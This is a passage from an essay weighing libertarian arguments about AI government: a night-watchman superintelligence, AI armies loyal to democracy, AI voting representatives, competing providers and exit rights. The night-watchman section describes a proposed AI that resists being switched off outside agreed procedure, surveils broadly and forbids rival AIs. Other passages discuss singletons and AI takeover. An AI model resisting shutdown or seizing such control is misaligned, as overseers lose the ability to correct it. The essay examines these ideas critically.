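Nozick's argument would also give such an AI a great deal of power. Suppose it punishes an innocent person once in 10,000 cases and the town's human court does so once in 100. The human court is dangerously unreliable by the AI's standards, so the AI could forbid it to try any of the AI's clients. In return, the AI would owe the residents protection, which it could easily provide. Nozick would accept each of these steps, and together they could leave the town with no human judges.

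### A night watchman with many duties

The Night Watchman is one of Alexander's own five visions of AI government, which he ranks from weakest to strongest. Parekh lists them in order as Kemalist AI, President Claude, a Parliament of Angels, the Night Watchman and God. A watchman has far less to do than a president whom voters can dismiss, but it ranks higher because it has to be able to defeat everybody, including people who would like to get rid of it.

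*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* applies a similar idea to whole countries. The United States and China, or another coalition, would build an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to prevent invasions, genocides and engineered plagues. It would leave ordinary murders to national police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would warn that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead anyway, the watchman would destroy Russia's weapons without hurting anyone.

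To stay in charge, the watchman would also have to prevent rival superintelligences, so it would supervise or forbid the training of powerful AIs everywhere. It would need enough surveillance to catch a terrorist growing a virus, and it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off outside the agreed procedure. The proposal also gives it duties that have little to do with force, which are to stop countries from claiming distant parts of space too early and to ban underhanded negotiating tactics. For example, the United States could not pressure Muslim countries into signing a treaty by threatening to publish drawings of Muhammad.

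The threat would be offensive, but a drawing isn't force by any ordinary definition. People who fear that a limited enforcer will expand its powers usually imagine this taking decades, but this proposal already expands them, for well-meant reasons.

Even a watchman that only prevented violence would need someone to define violence. One reader of the proposal asked whether trespassing or squatting counts, and what the watchman should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to make arrests. According to the proposal, China might demand an exception for Taiwan in exchange for its support. If it got one, the watchman would permit an invasion of Taiwan while preventing most other invasions.

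The definition also has to specify who can be a victim. Yudkowsky's Sysop would step in if you created a conscious being on your computer and tormented it. If pigs also count, the same rule would shut down most pig farms. Whoever decided which beings count would settle some of the most bitter arguments in politics while appearing only to ban violence.

Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) similarly objected that the Singularity Institute's guidelines didn't rigorously define words such as "good" and "mistaken", so the rich organisations that could afford to build the most powerful AIs would define them to suit themselves. He wanted democratic governments to regulate AI and an agency to enforce the rules. That would be an improvement, because voters could remove the people making the decision, but "force" would be just as hard to define.

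The proposal lets people change or retire the watchman if all the world's major powers agree. This stops a passing majority from changing it, but also makes mistakes in its instructions hard to fix. If there were ten major powers and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of supporting a sensible reform, the chance of all ten supporting it would be about 11 per cent. One reader suggested giving several watchmen separate territories and letting people move between them. People could then leave a watchman they objected to, as long as the watchmen didn't fight and each let people go.

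### AI soldiers who are loyal to democracy

In Alexander's most limited vision, an army of AIs aligned to democracy itself has only the power that soldiers have traditionally had to refuse orders. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball shares Alexander's worry about rulers who no longer need willing soldiers, and adds that a state funded by data centres wouldn't need willing taxpayers either. He thinks no amount of economic growth would justify the loss of freedom that could follow.

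Replacing human officials with AI would remove a similar check. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* describes a Chinese system that searched more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began switching it off in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. A ruler who depends on such officials can't do everything he wants, even though these officials were protecting themselves and some were presumably corrupt. The essay adds that a dictator who replaced them would still depend on a few engineers. Those engineers could secretly change what an AI army was loyal to.

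The label "Kemalist" comes from Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic. Turkey's generals saw themselves as the guardians of his legacy, and they forced four elected governments out of office between 1960 and 1997. Their record is a warning about soldiers who are loyal to a constitution as they understand it. If a president postponed an election by three months because of an epidemic, an AI army would have to decide whether this was a sensible precaution or the start of a coup. A wrong decision would do limited damage if the army could only refuse orders, but if it could also remove the president, it would be governing.

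It would also need a definition of democracy that could change. An army trained in 1900 to defend American democracy might have seen nothing wrong with an election in which most women couldn't vote. Its makers could let the legislature retrain it, but then a party that wanted to end elections would retrain it first. The makers could instead require a large majority for any change, as constitutions do, and accept that the army's definition would sometimes be out of date.

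*How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, supports something close to this. It argues that companies should train AI to respect liberty and that giving the government control of AI would be dangerous. Its example is Anthropic, which refused to sign a Pentagon contract without a promise that the military wouldn't use its AI for autonomous killer robots or domestic mass surveillance. A Pentagon official objected that a supplier was inserting its own policy preferences into military operations. An AI that refuses unjust orders has to get its idea of injustice from somebody, and in this case a private company would supply it, though libertarians may well prefer Anthropic's views to the Pentagon's.

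### Representatives that their owners can overrule

Alexander's third vision gives everyone a personal AI representative. You might train it by writing essays, filling in a questionnaire, or naming a political commentator and listing where you disagree with them. It votes as you would if you were smarter, knew more and could spend thousands of hours negotiating with everyone else's representatives. You can overrule it at any time and cast your own vote.

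An AI that read the full text of every ballot measure would catch tricks that busy voters might miss. Alexander complains that in California, where voters decide many laws directly, interest groups propose measures like an "End Homelessness Act" that spends one cent on homelessness and 10 billion dollars on the groups themselves.

The power to overrule is hard to use when there are many decisions to check. If the representatives settled 10,000 questions a year, Ann would need over 800 hours to spend five minutes on each one. She could ask to hear only about important decisions, but her AI would have to judge which ones she would find important.

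Letting owners overrule their AIs could also undo the bargains that make the parliament useful. Suppose Ann's AI agrees to support Bob's swimming pool in return for his support for her library. The library passes, and Ann then overrules her AI and votes against the pool. If owners can do this freely, no representative can make a promise that others will trust, but if they can't, Ann has to keep a promise she has never heard of. Giving everyone a week to object before a bargain takes effect would be a reasonable compromise, though a large bargain might then have to start again every time somebody objected.

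Being able to overrule an AI doesn't let a person opt out of the parliament's laws. If the parliament votes 600 to 400 to fine people who skip check-ups, Ann must pay when she skips hers, even if she overruled her AI and voted no. The parliament makes majority rule better informed but doesn't limit what the majority may demand.

### Competing AI providers

People might not need a vote if they could switch to another AI. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues for a world with many AIs from competing companies, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He says large language models lack the network effects that lock people into an operating system, so switching can stay almost effortless. He also wants people to use one company's AI to check another's, which might catch an AI representative that was secretly voting for its maker's interests.

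Naam's point about switching is plausible for a chatbot that answers questions. An AI that has measured Sam's blood sugar for ten years is much harder to replace, because a new one would start without those readings. Sam could switch easily if the old AI had to give his records to the new one in a usable form. A contract could require that, and even a minimal state would enforce the contract.

Competition could still end in one winner. Suppose two AI companies start at the same size, and one doubles its capacity every six months while the other takes nine. After three years the first is four times as large as the second, and after six years it is 16 times as large. That needn't matter much to someone buying food, because the smaller company's bread feeds them just as well. But Nozick pointed out that a protection agency that loses every fight is nearly worthless to its clients, so they switch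 to the winner. Competition is therefore much more likely to last among AIs that supply goods than among AIs that enforce rules.

People could also lose control of every company even if several survive. Dean Ball suggests in a Harvard lecture, which OpenAI published as an essay, that if every firm hands its decisions to machines to keep up, the market may come to serve the demands of machines at least as much as those of people. Customers could still choose a supplier, but every supplier might be giving machines more control.

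Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Yudkowsky and Atkins started from that belief, so their dispute with Naam is largely factual. A competitive market in AIs would be a disaster if one bad AI in 300 could kill everyone, but it would probably be safer than a Sysop if the other 299 could stop the bad one.

### Choosing among communities

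Nozick ends his book with a proposal he calls a framework for utopia. He asks readers to imagine that they could create any world they liked, but that everyone in it could leave and create another. You might design a world in which you were king, but your subjects would leave for worlds in which they weren't subjects. The worlds that lasted would be those whose members couldn't do better elsewhere.

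People can't create worlds, so the nearest real equivalent is many communities that anyone may found, join or leave. Nozick thought no single way of life could be best for people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and Moses. A community could therefore have rules that a libertarian would not accept from a state, as long as its members chose them.

One town could then let an AI set bedtimes, ban pastries and require a five-kilometre walk before dinner, and a libertarian who argues from rights should not object. The town next door could use AI only for medicine, and a third could refuse it entirely. Residents would learn which arrangement suited them by trying it, which also answers some of Hayek's worries about a planner with only one plan.

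Somebody has to stop these communities from attacking each other and from locking people in. Nozick gives that job to the minimal state. A Sysop could also do it. Yudkowsky thought it possible, though unlikely, that different communities would live under their own rules on top of the Sysop's. Either way, people who leave a community are still subject to the enforcer.

### Whether people can really leave

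An exit right is a practical freedom to leave an arrangement without losing the means to live. Permission to leave isn't enough if people have nowhere else they could live. AI provision should generally make leaving easier, because a town where food and housing are almost free can take in newcomers at little cost. It is less clear that AI provision would be enough for a child, for someone who depends on a single AI, or for people who want nothing to do with AI.

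Suppose Lena is born in the town where the AI runs everything. She never agreed to its rules. She is allowed to leave at 18, but the AI has arranged her days since she was a baby, and she has never cooked a meal or made an appointment. She may also sincerely love the town, partly because she was raised to love it. Nozick saw that children were a problem for his framework. He said that somebody must make sure they know about the alternatives, but admitted that parents may have moved to a strict community so that their children wouldn't hear about a permissive community 100 miles away.

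Courts already face a similar question. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice Douglas objected that the court should have asked the children, since one of them might want to be a pianist or an astronaut. For Lena, a fair rule might require that she learn to manage without the AI, spend some time elsewhere before she is 18, and have a home to go to if she decides to leave. These requirements are sensible, but they amount to an education policy, and an enforcer that imposed them on every community would be doing much more than preventing force.

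Mira has a rare disease, and only the AI in her town can make the drug that keeps her alive. Sam needs insulin, which plenty of AIs could make. Mira is legally free to leave, but she can save only three months' supply, and a rival AI would need six months to learn to make her drug. She would run out three months before the rival could supply her.

Nozick's theory gives Mira no right to take the treatment with her when she leaves, since he lets the inventor of a drug refuse to sell it. If she had fallen ill as an adult, she could have asked for a contract that guaranteed her supply wherever she lived, and the minimal state would have enforced it. She couldn't have done that if she was born ill, so her right to exit would require the AI's owner to keep supplying her or give the recipe to a competitor. Either requirement would give her a kind of welfare right, though an inexpensive one. A libertarian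 who relies on exit to justify strict communities has to accept some duty like this, or admit that exit doesn't justify them for people like Mira.

A village that wants no AI at all can refuse everything the AI offers and still have to live with it. Yudkowsky thought people who preferred ordinary human life might keep the Earth. He suggested this would be fair if the share of humanity that stayed was at least as large as Earth's share of the Solar System's mass. That share is about three millionths, so about 24,000 of today's eight billion people would be enough. But even then, he expected the Sysop to keep an unobtrusive presence on Earth to make sure nobody built a hell polis or a weapon.

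The villagers could fairly say that this isn't a life without AI. Their neighbours could answer that a village laboratory might produce a plague that kills people everywhere. In a discussion of the night-watchman proposal, one reader suggested AI inspectors that look only for such weapons and forget everything else. That would protect the villagers' privacy, but it wouldn't help people who object to the AI's presence. Human inspectors might be a better compromise if the village is small and has no dangerous equipment. If anyone could make a plague in a kitchen, the villagers probably wouldn't be allowed to live without AI.

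### Whether classical liberals can welcome AI government

In 2026, people who want a smaller state began arguing about this. Dean Ball sees the state as a tragic necessity, so he is curious about AI that could do its work, but he also said he was wary of top-down projects to remake the world, even libertarian ones. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* replies that having AI do the state's work is obviously such a project. Classical liberals want the government to leave companies alone because they fear an all-powerful state. But some of those companies believe they are building what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a single agency that makes the decisions for the whole world. Leaving them alone might therefore produce the kind of power classical liberals fear most.

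Ball answered that he doesn't think a singleton is likely. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which changed the world in ways nobody could have predicted. People didn't choose much of this change, and a reasonable person might have opposed it, but he thinks it turned out for the better. The comparison is useful because nobody centrally planned the Industrial Revolution. It also shows how little the freedom to opt out can protect people, since a weaver who refused to work in the new mills could still lose his living to them.

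A reader of Compact's essay joked that if being ruled by a computer is bad, consumers will stop buying the computer. The joke works because a household that stopped buying it would change nothing if the police and the army kept using it.

In his Harvard lecture in October, Ball urged his audience to reject the idea that AI will inevitably take over, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). But preventing a takeover might require a stronger state. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile account of the same lecture, reports that Ball was willing to give up some classical liberal principles by restricting knowledge about AI to a trusted few, and perhaps by nationalising the industry. The Salient infers that a few companies, presumably including his employer, would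 end up with a government-protected monopoly. The danger is real, because a government that can decide who may know how to build AI can also keep the best AI for itself.

Classical liberals could accept AI in some parts of government and reject it in others. A land registry, a contract court or a fire service run by AI could save people a great deal of money, and people who preferred a human alternative could keep using one. Ball's essay on soldiers and taxpayers gives a reason to treat the police and the army differently. Human enforcement is expensive, which is part of why governments have listened to the people who pay for it and carry it out. An AI police force that cost almost nothing would remove one of libertarians' oldest complaints about the state, but it would also remove some of the state's reasons to stay small.
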